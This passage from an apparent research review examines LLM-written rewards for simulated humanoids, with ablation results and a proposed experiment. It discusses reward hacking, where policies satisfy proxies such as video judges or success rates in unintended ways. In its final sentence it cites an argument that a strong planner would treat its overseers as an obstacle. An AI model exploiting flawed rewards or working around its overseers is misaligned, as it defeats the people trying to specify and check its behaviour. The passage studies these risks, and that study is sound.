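The opposing view is that these failures come from poor feedback and that better methods will fix them. Lee and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. In the task where Eureka's humanoid threw the package, their humanoid succeeded every time after an early round of search. But it scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction, because it leaned on the package with its body instead of pushing it with its hands.

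The model that watched the videos noticed that the hands were barely touching the package. It then rewrote the reward for pushing:

pushing reward = forward progress × the smaller of the two hands' contact scores

If either hand loses contact, the humanoid gets no reward for moving the package. By the end of the search, the score for following the instruction had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka, while the success rate remained at 100%.

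Lee and colleagues also added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time. These are the averages for the package task and a task in which an arm plugs in a charger:

| System | Following the instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Also starting from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also analysing video | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Also dividing the task into subtasks | 0.84 | 1.00 |

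Nearly all of the improvement in following instructions came from the video analysis, but a wider search then helped too. When the system tried eight rewards per round instead of one, the instruction-following score rose from 0.46 to 0.84 and the success rate rose from 20% to 100%. Stronger optimisation improved both measures in this case, presumably because the search chose rewards by how well the policies carried out each part of the instruction.

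This result calls for caution, partly because each figure is an average of only three runs. Different language models guided the search and scored how well the policies followed instructions, but both came from OpenAI and may miss some of the same mistakes. If so, a wider search could find behaviour that both models score highly but a person would judge wrong.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* adds to this worry. For policies with high benchmark scores, its video judge's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people's ratings. For weaker policies, the judge was about as close to the benchmark as people were. Some of the disagreement could come from errors in the benchmark, since a high score can be undeserved. But if the judge really is less reliable for good policies, its ratings will become less useful for guiding the search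 as the policies improve. The judge had also been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers discovered only because people watched the clips too.

Video judges and rubrics are themselves proxies for what people want. Adding one can correct mistakes that a simple success rate would miss, as the package task shows, but it also gives a stronger designer something new to exploit. Whether the gap closes will depend on whether the judges improve at least as fast as the systems they judge.

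Current evidence fairly clearly suggests that stronger optimisation of a fixed, flawed reward often makes behaviour worse. It is much less clear what happens when somebody keeps correcting the reward. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the gap can shrink if the feedback covers what people care about, but none of these studies measured what happens as the model that writes the rewards becomes more capable.

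### An experiment that could decide it

Researchers could test this directly by varying the designer and the feedback separately:

1. Choose three language models of clearly different ability to write the rewards.
2. Let each one run the same search with three kinds of feedback: the benchmark score alone, the score plus a video judge, and the score plus comments from people.
3. Train policies on the final rewards for several lengths of time.
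4. Ask people from outside the project to rate the policies, and measure quantities such as contact force. Keep these results out of the search.

The ratings in the last step have to come from people who had no part in the search, since otherwise they would be one more thing for the designer to optimise. The possible results would support different conclusions:

| As the designer becomes more capable | Conclusion |
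|---|---|
| Scores rise and outside ratings fall, whatever the feedback | Stronger optimisation widens the gap, and these kinds of feedback don't prevent it |
| Ratings fall only when the feedback is the score alone | Narrow feedback causes the problem, and better feedback can fix it |
| Scores and ratings both rise, whatever the feedback | More capable designers close the gap themselves |

A well-equipped laboratory could afford the experiment. With two humanoid tasks and five repeats, it would need 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 90 searches. The 93 humanoid searches in the iterative reward design study took about 2,200 hours on high-end graphics processors. Longer training and the time of the people involved would add to the cost.

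A reassuring result would still leave some doubt, because Pan and colleagues found that behaviour can change abruptly, and all three designers might be below the point at which it does. Including tasks with known loopholes, such as hopping backwards, would let the researchers check whether more capable designers close those loopholes or lead agents to them. But a simulated humanoid can't deceive the people who rate it, so the experiment wouldn't test Byrnes's argument that a strong planner would treat its overseers as an obstacle.
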